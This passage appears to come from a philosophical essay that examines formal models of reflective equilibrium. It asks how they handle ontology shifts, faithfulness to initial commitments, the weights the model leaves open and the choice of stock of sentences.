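*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) followed this with a more thorough numerical study. In later comparisons with deliberately conservative methods, the model did better for some weights, mostly those that favoured account and systematicity. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every agent was certain to reach an equilibrium, but their communities rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. So people who start with different values may each reach an equilibrium without coming to agree.

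The paper mentions two reasons for including faithfulness. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and they set the topic. An ontology shift weakens the first reason, because the agent has learned that its commitments used bad categories, but the second still holds. If the physician started again and decided to care only about the price of medicines, he would have changed the topic instead of improving on his old wish for his patients. The second reason therefore supports keeping some connection with the old value, though not necessarily the closest one.

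How close the agent should stay depends on the weights, which the model doesn't determine. Beisbart and colleagues show that their examples give the same results for a range of weights around the ones they chose. But an agent that gave enough weight to faithfulness would keep all five verdicts, and nothing in the model shows that it would be wrong.

The result also depends on the stock of sentences, just as it depended on the choice of basic terms for the agent with the weather goal. Suppose we add one sentence, R, which means "a, b, c, d and e". R adds no content beyond the five verdicts, but the agent can now adopt it as her only principle. It implies all five verdicts and has more consequences than P or Q, so she gets a simple theory without giving anything up. Beisbart and colleagues note that a stock of sentences can leave out some of these conjunctions, so that an agent can't turn just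 any theory into a single principle. Someone still has to decide which conjunctions to leave out.

An ontology shift is a further difficulty because the model must include every relevant sentence from the beginning. We could include sentences from both ontologies, but the agent would also need to know which new sentences follow from which old ones. For the temperature goal, someone would have to specify whether "the region is at the right temperature" implies a sentence about motion or one about entropy, and that choice would already determine the agent's new goal.
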